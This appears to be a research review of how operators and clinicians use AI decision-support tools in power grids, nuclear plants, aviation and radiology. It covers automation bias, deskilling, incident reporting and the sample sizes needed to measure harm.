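The article calls for AI that explains what it can and cannot do, lets operators explore alternatives, alerts them when something goes wrong and lets them return to manual control. It also argues that operators need feedback on the results of joint decisions and a role they find meaningful, because current decision-support systems often add to monotonous monitoring. These requirements are sensible, and a better screen would not solve the problems behind the last two.

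The article also warns, using a hypothetical example, that an operator who trusts the AI too much in an emergency might fail to relieve a congested line by hand, causing widespread outages. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how far people can oversee such systems in practice.

The article is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for these networks. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project has defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI, along with ways to measure operators' trust and workload. These are plans for gathering evidence, and the results should be more informative than the requirements.

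### Experiments with operators

The most relevant published study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), tested GridOptions with all eight senior TenneT operators who used it, one at a time, in the real control room. Few studies of AI in any industry include every user of a working product.

Each operator did 11 small tasks, such as finding a particular view. Four completed them all without a problem, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but were positive about what AI could do for their work.

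Three of the eight then worked more freely on a few larger tasks, and they rated usability at 92 out of 100 and workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of them for doing especially well on the small tasks, so that unfamiliarity would not distort the ratings. They added a weaker performer for comparison. This was reasonable for judging the design, but the ratings are weak evidence of how the tool would suit operators who find it difficult, or anyone using it on a stressful shift.

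The scores show that operators could use the software, but not whether they made good decisions with it. Viebahn and colleagues say that the test included no cases in which the AI gave a poorer solution. The test therefore could not measure overreliance, which the tool's design is meant to reduce. They suggest testing for overreliance and under higher workload.

The only clue in the recordings is that operators sometimes skipped the last two of 20 expected steps, in which they would open a drawing of the substation and see which switches to operate. The researchers explain that the operators already knew the switching actions. Skipping these steps may reflect expertise, but it could also be the start of a habit of not checking. Only a test with wrong switching actions could show which it is.

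*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, describes information scattered across many systems. When forecasts turn out wrong, operators have to search these systems quickly for a solution. They would probably rate their workload higher on such days.

These sources on the Dutch grid are not independent of each other. Jan Viebahn of TenneT was lead author on the operator study, co-wrote the articles by Mussi's and Leyli-abadi's teams, and was Koster's company mentor. The sources overlap because few people work on the subject and a company's own researchers can get into a control room more easily than outsiders. But no independent team has confirmed the favourable scores.

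A larger experiment used a simulated chemical plant, which is closer to a refinery than to a power grid. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) combined questionnaires from 47 participants with eye tracking, other physiological measurements and records of how they handled alarms. Participants who trusted the AI more showed signs of being more relaxed. Those who considered its recommendations important tended to react faster, but were also more likely to feel that the AI added to their workload.

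Participants who thought the AI's benefits outweighed the extra work acknowledged more of its suggestions and silenced more alarms. Silencing an alarm can mean that the operator has understood the problem or wants the noise to stop. These results are correlations, so they do not establish that trust improved performance. Participants may have felt better about the AI because they were already coping well.

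There is even less research on nuclear operators. Bach and colleagues found only the robot experiment. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States are combining a fault-diagnosis program with generative AI that explains the program's findings to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Clear explanations should help when the diagnosis is right, but a fluent explanation may also make operators more likely to believe a wrong diagnosis, so a test should include both right and wrong diagnoses.

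As in aviation, much of the other research is about how AI can monitor people. Gursel and colleagues reviewed how AI could detect or reduce human error in industries including nuclear power and oil and gas. They note that human error contributed to disasters such as Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon.

### How nuclear regulators review control rooms

Nuclear regulators pay close attention to operators, largely because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. While many alarms were going off, a misleading indicator light led operators to think a valve had closed, and they cut back cooling water that the reactor needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required control-room designs to reflect human factors principles.

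The NRC's guide for reviewing this work, NUREG-0711, has 12 elements. A company that wants to build a reactor has to explain which tasks it gives to people and which to machines, analyse what those tasks demand, and plan staffing, procedures and training around them. Operating crews then work through normal operation, accidents and equipment failures in a realistic simulator to show that the complete control room supports their work. The final element is a plan to monitor human performance once the plant is running.

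The guide applies whether or not the equipment contains AI. If a company proposed an AI adviser for the control room of a new reactor, reviewers could ask to see crews using the adviser in a simulator, including when the adviser failed. The guide's final element also covers long-term use, which is largely missing from the studies in Bach and colleagues' survey.

The review mainly covers applications for new reactors and for changes to existing licences, so it does not cover most of the AI that plants now use. Plants can make many smaller changes without the NRC's prior approval if their own assessment finds little effect on safety. A search tool for engineers is normally not part of the licensed design, which probably helps explain how NIVA could become available to the whole fleet after a six-month pilot.

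This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because an engineer has time to check an answer and other people usually review a new procedure before anyone uses it. But AI can still affect a control room that contains none. If an engineer relies on an incomplete answer from an AI tool while revising an emergency procedure, and the reviewer checks the draft with the same tool, the operators may follow a flawed procedure.

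Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* reported in 2024 that the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators were preparing joint guidance on AI. They published it that September as a set of principles that cover human factors but create no new requirements. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, so the review process could be different by the time someone applies to put an AI adviser in a control room.

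### Missing studies and unpublished ones

Of the three industries, energy appears to have the least public evidence on how people use AI. Radiology has reader studies and the MASAI trial. Air traffic control has simulator experiments with professional controllers, though some used simulated advice or simpler automation. For the power grid, the best evidence on a tool in service is the study of eight TenneT operators. The review by Kargarnovin and colleagues had no category for energy.

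The comparison is somewhat unfair to grid research, because the grid has few real-time tools to study. TenneT has also published more about how operators use GridOptions than the FAA has about how controllers use SMART.

In nuclear power, much of the missing evidence may be unpublished. The Halden project in Norway has run simulator experiments with licensed operators since the 1980s, mostly on conventional automation, and many of its reports go first to the organisations that fund it. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that industry groups helped develop and validate the AI tool NIVA, so these groups presumably know something about how staff used it during the pilot. The launch announcement omits how often users received wrong answers or noticed them.

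An important study of GridOptions had not been done, rather than done and left unpublished. The people who evaluated the tool in 2025 listed a test with poorer advice as future work, although they already had access to the control room and every user.

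## Why so few studies measure safety itself

TenneT's operators rated GridOptions highly, and the FAA has counted the minutes that SMART saved, but neither result shows whether anyone is safer. Most researchers who study how people use AI measure something other than harm, usually for practical reasons. Serious harm is rare in well-run industries and can take months or years to appear.

### Four things a study can measure

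| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| User opinion | Ratings of trust, workload or ease of use | Whether people are willing to use the tool, and what they dislike about it | Whether they make better decisions with it |
| Joint performance | Accuracy of radiologists who read scans with the software | Whether people do the task better with the AI than without it | Whether the remaining mistakes would hurt anyone |
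| Precursor events | Losses of separation between aircraft | Whether situations that can lead to harm have become rarer | Whether each of those situations is as dangerous as before |
| Harm | Deaths and injuries | Whether people are safer | Why, unless someone also recorded how people used the tool |

Precursor events and harm are both safety outcomes. Opinion and joint performance are surrogates.

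Opinions are the easiest evidence to collect, and researchers can ask for them before the AI exists. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery. Experts wrote the advice that a future AI might give, and five of the perfusionists tried a prototype that displayed it. They succeeded at 84% of the tasks and liked the idea. They also wanted to stay in control, and most preferred explanations in the form of a decision tree. These findings can help designers, but they don't show whether patients would do better. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, who may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

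Joint performance is closer to safety, and researchers can measure it on old cases whose correct answers they know. Precursor events are closer still, but they can become less frequent while the risk of an accident rises. For example, an airspace might have 100 losses of separation a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, so the expected number of collisions is 0.1 a year. An AI tool might halve the losses of separation, but if the remaining 50 happen mostly when the AI is wrong and the controller has stopped watching closely, each could be three times as likely to end in a collision. The expected number of collisions would then rise to 0.15 a year.

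### How many cases it takes

The main obstacle to measuring harm is the number of cases. To compare a rate without AI (p₁) with a rate with AI (p₂), statisticians use this standard approximation:

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. At a 5% significance level, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With 80% power, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84.

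For a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05² gives 115, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 900 cases per group.

| What the study has to detect | Without AI | With AI | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become more accurate | 80% | 85% | 900 |
| Harm doubles | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| Harm halves | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
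| Harm falls by a fifth | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 352,000 |
| Harm halves | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.7 million |

When AI halves the rate of a rare harm, the formula gives a group size of about 47 divided by the original rate. The study therefore needs enough cases to produce about 47 harms in the group without AI and half as many in the group with it, however rare the harm is. If the harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients, a hospital with 10,000 suitable patients a year would need more than nine years to fill both groups. If it occurs on 1 in 100,000 flights, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would need about 26 years.

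Accuracy is easier to study than harm, partly because researchers can choose a set of scans in which half show a tumour, even if the real share is under 1%, and have the same radiologists read them with and without AI. Studies of harm can't use either method, because nobody can pick out in advance the patients who will come to harm, or treat the same patient twice.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true when each user handles many of them, because some users make more errors than others. If each doctor reads 50 cases and the correlation between results from the same doctor is only 0.02, the required number roughly doubles, from 900 to about 1,800 cases per group, or 36 doctors. GridOptions had eight users in total when Viebahn and colleagues tested it.

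Large trials are possible where an organisation already handles huge numbers of similar cases, as the Swedish breast-screening programme did for the MASAI trial. A grid operator has too few emergencies for a trial of that size.

### What a clean record is worth

An organisation without enough data for a comparison may point out that nothing has gone wrong so far. By the rule of three, after n uses without harm, the true rate of harm may still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

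By 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights. Even if none of those reroutes caused harm, that record alone could not rule out a rate of one harmful reroute in 60. The real rate is almost certainly much lower, because controllers and airlines check the suggestions and can change a route again later. People can conclude this from what they know about the checks, but the 180 flights add little evidence for it.

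Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 uses without harm. A single harm in those uses raises the upper limit by more than half, to about 1.6 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the uses are alike and that someone would have noticed any harm. The uses may not be alike if the software was updated partway through, and harm may go unnoticed if a tool's mistakes take months to appear.

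### When opinion and performance disagree

Two thirds of the studies in the survey by Bach and colleagues used only subjective measures. This matters because people's opinions of a tool do not always match how well they work with it. Subjective and objective measures sometimes agree, as in one driving study in the survey, where both showed a lower workload with AI than in manual driving.

The clearest counterexample is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a series of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI offered suggestions and recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simpler designs, people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, while in the others they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click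 a button to see it. The paper calls these added steps cognitive forcing functions, because they were meant to make people think before accepting the advice.

Averaged over all the questions, people chose the right ingredient to replace 56% of the time with the simpler designs and 57% with forcing. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 8% of the time with the simpler designs and 27% with forcing. Without any AI, people answered 49% of the same questions correctly. Someone who saw only the average accuracy would have concluded that the AI helped and that the choice of design did not matter.

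People who trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it did worse on the questions it got wrong. This correlation is the firmer result. Bach and colleagues summarize the study as showing that people did worse with the designs they rated best, which is slightly too strong. Average trust and preference were a little higher for the simpler designs, but the differences were not statistically significant, and people found the two kinds of design equally demanding.

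A 15-minute food quiz is very different from hospital work, and the participants had little at stake. But the experiment shows how such a divergence can arise. When the AI is right three times out of four, accepting its advice is easy and usually works. Users who don't find out which answers were wrong have little reason to rate the tool lower because of them.

The disagreement between measures of mental load in a study of drone swarms is harder to interpret. *Towards evaluating the impact of swarm robotic control strategy* (Paas, Coffey and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of controlling a swarm. According to Bach and colleagues, operators found a tangible interface, with physical objects to handle, more mentally demanding than a digital one, but their heart rate variability, which tends to fall under mental strain, did not indicate a higher load.

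The heart monitor may not have been more accurate than the operators. Heart rate variability also responds to movement and breathing, and a small real difference in effort might not affect it. The operators may have been describing unfamiliarity or annoyance when they reported mental effort. Neither measure shows which interface leads to fewer crashes. An objective measure can be as indirect a measure of safety as a questionnaire, so replacing questionnaires with objective measures is not enough.

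Questionnaires are still useful because a company can learn in a week whether operators dislike a tool, and those who do may not use it, as Swissgrid found with its Optimizer. Problems arise when a company treats the answers as evidence that the tool is safe.

### Skills that fade

Even a large study can miss harm that develops slowly, such as the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. This survey also measured opinions, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether the worry is justified.

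The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used data from four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

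Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done on days without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This does not show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, since the reason for the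 examination was unknown for 37% of them.

In a less noticed result, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. This makes the findings even harder to interpret. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. If the first explanation is right, it creates a problem for trials, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. A trial that compared only the later groups would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from AI, because the comparison would be with doctors whom the AI had made worse.

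Randomly assigning patients does not show whether doctors lose skill, because the same doctors treat both groups and all of them use the AI. Researchers instead have to compare doctors who use AI with doctors who do not, or test the same doctors repeatedly. The number of doctors then limits the study more than the number of patients does.

In one of several letters the journal published in reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted some of their effort from spotting growths to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each finding. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Such a shift is plausible, but the Polish researchers could not test for it because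 they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials are needed to establish whether the effect is real.

A prospective trial in Norway has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, but this was no better than before the AI once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the patients.

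The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, a rough calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent puts the change between a fall of five points and a rise of nearly three. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose software fails for a day, and the Norwegian result to a hospital that gives the software up. The studies also used different software and counted different growths. They are not fully independent, because Yuichi Mori was an author of both.

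Other evidence does not settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although doctors may improve over that time anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

All these researchers measured detection, which is itself a surrogate. It is a better surrogate than most, because patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctor has a higher adenoma detection rate, but the evidence for this comes mainly from doctors working without AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in diagnosis, warns that much of the increase in detection with AI comes from very small adenomas, so the detection rate does not directly show how much cancer is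 prevented. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas (the most worrying kind) found per colonoscopy was practically the same before and after. That is mildly reassuring, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can in principle cover every use of a tool, including rare cases that a study would need decades to collect. A report can reveal a problem with how people use AI only if it includes what the AI advised and what the user did with the advice. The main American reporting systems were set up for other purposes and differ in how much of this they record.

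| | Medical devices | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a report | A death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one | An accident or serious incident, or a voluntary report of a safety concern | Specified events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown |
| Record of what the AI advised | Depends on the reporter's description | Flight recorders can hold some cockpit advice; for ground tools it depends on separate logs | Depends on whether the plant's investigation looks for it |
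| Record of what the user did | Depends on the reporter's description | Often detailed, from recorders, radar and radio | Often detailed for control-room operators, less so for engineers |

The FDA requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain harms involving medical devices, and its rules count user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm. But somebody has to suspect the device before a report is made. Karraz and Shahin note that a hospital can trace a wrong recommendation to a logged output, and that it cannot do this for the oversights that may follow when the software raises no alert. They expect those oversights to become more common as clinicians come to trust the software. Software can store a negative result as easily as a positive one, but a hospital would have to match the stored results with later diagnoses to find the oversights, and a reporting system that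 relies on complaints does not do that.

Aviation comes closest to recording both the advice people receive and how they respond to it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision-avoidance system was issuing commands to climb. Investigators could reconstruct the conflicting advice and the crew's response from the recordings. Pilots and controllers can also report less serious problems confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, using a form that covers their judgements and decisions as well as the events. These reports can explain why someone followed bad advice, but only if that person realised it was bad.

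But the recorders are in the aircraft, and most of the newer AI is on the ground. If a SMART reroute led to a problem, the flight data would show where the aircraft went but not why a planner had accepted the suggestion. Delta counts accepted suggestions, so someone presumably logs the responses, and investigators could probably find out if they knew to ask.

Nuclear plants must send the NRC a written report on specified events, usually within 60 days, and discuss the causes and circumstances of any human performance problem that led to the event. This reporting works better for direct errors, such as an operator opening the wrong valve, than for the latent conditions that a search tool can create. If a wrong answer from the tool led to a bad repair plan and a pump later failed, the report would start with the pump. Investigators would have to trace the repair plan back to an engineer's search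 and find out what the tool had answered. Plants also keep internal records of much smaller problems, which may be more useful, but outsiders rarely see them.

Even complete incident reports would omit how often a tool was used. If a tool is named in 10 reports in its first year and 30 in its second, it may have become more dangerous, or three times as many hospitals may have bought it. Reports also omit bad advice that users rejected, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often users catch the AI's mistakes.

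## Whether findings from other settings can fill the gap

A hospital manager or grid operator could argue that findings from other settings make the missing studies less important. Psychologists have studied for decades how people follow automated advice, and hundreds of recent experiments cover advice from AI. On this view, if people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a company can allow for that without running experiments on its own staff.

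Findings from other settings can fill the gap only if people have the same habits of mind in every setting, if the participants in the experiments resemble the people who work in aviation, healthcare and energy, and if the systems they used resemble those now entering service. The evidence for the first condition is good, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

### The same mistakes in students, pilots and radiologists

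Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University did much of the early work on automation bias, with support from NASA. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not signal it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

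In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

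Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although accurate information on the same screen contradicted them.

Yet the aid improved performance overall, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. Students responded correctly to about 11 more events when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. The aid was wrong 12% of the time. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, it would have stopped helping at an error rate of about 20%. So the same habit can make a tool useful or harmful, depending on how often the tool is wrong and how much each mistake matters.

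On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. People can apparently rely on a tool too much while trusting it less than its reliability warrants, which is another reason not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of reliance.

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three of the remedies reduced neither kind of error: adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, and telling students beforehand that they must check. Explaining the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. The result for pairs is a concern for industries that rely on a second reviewer. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to do, in imitation of a co-pilot's other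 duties, so a reviewer with nothing else to do might catch more.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one experiment shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said that the message alone would not justify doing so. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that some pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits "remembered" confirming signals that had never appeared. This is a problem for confidential reporting systems, because a pilot could honestly report having checked the advice against a second source when there was none.

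In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
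|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the advice was right. More experienced radiologists did much better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced misread more than half of those mammograms. The right and wrong advice was given on different mammograms, so some of the fall in accuracy may be due to harder images. Accuracy was also measured on a scale with several categories, and not every wrong rating would lead to a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy.

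A later study suggests how this can happen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, and that they looked less at those cases. This fits Karraz and Shahin's suspicion that clinicians search less carefully when software finds nothing. It also resembles what happened to Skitka's students when their aid was silent, although their task and machine were very different.

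In experiments, pilots, radiologists and students using a joystick all followed bad advice that they could have checked. This error is clearly general, but the experiments included far more bad advice than most products would give, so they don't show how often people make it at work.

### What happens on average

Individual experiments can mislead, so researchers also combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

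The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Very few of these papers were in the earlier analysis.

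| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 451 experiments |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results that include the AI alone | All 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |
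| When the AI gave an explanation | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |
| When participants were online crowdworkers | No significant difference | Smaller gains over people alone |

This is the best evidence that findings can still hold after the technology changes. The last comparison does not show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap and the newer figure shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 when the outlying experiments are excluded.

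The negative figures, often cited as evidence that adding a human makes things worse, matter if an organisation could let the AI work alone. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs to know whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it, and on average the answer is yes. It is also slightly harsh to compare the combination with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone in that experiment, because chance can affect which one that is.

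An average gain still does not show that a tool is safe, because neither analysis weights errors by the harm they could cause. If one of the events Skitka's students missed had been a fire, and their extra correct responses had been to routine radio calls, the flight would have been more dangerous despite the higher score.

Results also vary widely around these averages. The I² statistic estimates how much of the spread between results reflects real differences rather than chance. In the 2024 analysis, it was 97.7% for the comparison of human-AI combinations with the better of humans or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this variation with an experiment that kept the design, interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

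| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the AI on hotel reviews would have done better to accept all its suggestions, but when the task was changed to birds, they scored higher than either they or the AI did alone. Nothing else was changed. A power-grid operator would struggle to tell which of the two tasks is more like relieving an overloaded line.

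Across the 2024 experiments, people working with AI did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. These separate results are more useful than the overall average, because a company can measure how its staff and its AI perform separately. But that requires testing its own staff on its own task, which is the kind of study the borrowed findings were supposed to replace.

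The 2026 analysis has its own weaknesses. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include at the full-text stage. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The analysis also pools speed, accuracy and creative quality, although speed and accuracy are not interchangeable in an operating theatre.

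### Users who differ

Results do not transfer easily even between people in the same profession. Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). The effect of AI varied between radiologists, and years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict it. Sivakumar and colleagues note that low performers did not necessarily improve, while high performers stayed strong.

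This finding may be compatible with the mammography experiment, in which experience clearly helped, even though the two seem to conflict. Dratsch's team measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu's measured the overall effect of having AI. Experienced radiologists may reject more of the AI's mistakes but gain little from its correct answers, because they have already seen what it points out. A novice may gain more from the correct answers but lose that benefit by following the wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't tell from its radiologists' experience who should use the software.

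Students are an even riskier substitute for the intended users. Bach and colleagues' survey includes a medicine-sorting robot for people with Parkinson's disease. Tests with students went mostly well, but patients ran into many problems that the developers had not foreseen. The robot's procedure did not match the patients' varied ways of sorting medicines at home, which caused confusion and doubts about using it every day. Patients were also concerned about its speech, shape and size.

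Testing with students was probably enough to show whether the robot worked, but it could not reveal a clash with habits the students did not have. Tests with students would have the same limitation in a control room, where experienced operators know which instruments tend to be wrong and have routines that students lack. Those routines could make operators better than students at catching a bad recommendation, or quicker to dismiss a good one.

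Motivation also differs between settings. Online crowdworkers want to finish the task and get paid, and in the 2026 analysis they gained less from AI than other participants. A pilot may die if the AI's advice is wrong, which should encourage checking. But pilots in a simulator know they will survive, so even a study with the right professionals may not reproduce the real stakes. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that about a fifth of experiments on human-AI teaming took place in games, where losing has few consequences.

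### Systems that answer in sentences

The aid in Skitka's experiments issued short, fixed instructions, so a student could compare "press this button" with a gauge and see that the two conflicted. Much of the newer software is harder to check this way. Bach and colleagues cite a concern that AI systems, unlike conventional software, may produce a different output each time and change as they learn.

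That description does not fit every AI system. A program that scores mammograms normally gives the same score to the same image until somebody updates it, and ACAS X looks up its advice in a fixed table. Older research on alarms and automated advice should apply fairly well to such tools. It is less reliable for language models, which generate their answers and can word them differently each time.

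Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant asks an AI assistant how to isolate a pump before a repair. Five of the answer's six steps are correct, but it leaves out a valve. The engineer cannot simply accept or reject the answer, so the two acceptance rates used earlier to calculate joint error no longer describe the choice. To find the missing valve, the engineer has to read the plant's procedure, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary. In the older experiments, people often failed to check even when it took only a glance at another part of the screen.

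Variable output also makes it harder to learn when a tool fails. A controller may discover after a few months that an alarm is unreliable in heavy rain, but a language model might answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone phrases it differently. Users who notice this variation could become more careful. It could also expose errors, since two engineers who ask separately and get different answers know that something is wrong, though matching answers do not prove that both are right.

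It is reasonable to suspect that fluent prose makes bad advice more persuasive, but the 2026 analysis cannot settle this because it does not separate the effect of fluency from that of generative AI's other distinctive features. It also does not show how collaboration affects learning or the retention of skills. Its averages suggest that people gain about as much from working with language models as they did from working with earlier AI, but they could be making quite different mistakes.

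### What a company can borrow

General findings are strong enough to defeat the common argument that an AI system is safe because a person will catch its errors. Given the experiments on pilots and radiologists, a company that makes this argument should have to support it. The company can safely assume that some of its staff will follow wrong advice, that some will miss things the tool does not flag, and that neither experience nor having a second person check the work will reliably prevent these errors.

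The size of the problem in one setting is not a reliable guide to its size in another. Suppose a grid operator's AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 2%, or 200, are wrong. In Skitka's joystick experiment, students followed 64% of wrong instructions after ordinary training and 43% after an explanation of the errors. A company using these rates to estimate its risk of blackouts would expect staff to accept 128 bad recommendations, or 86 if the errors had been explained. The real number could easily lie outside that range. Trained operators with ten minutes to check might accept 20, while tired ones who have not seen a bad recommendation for months might accept nearly all of them.

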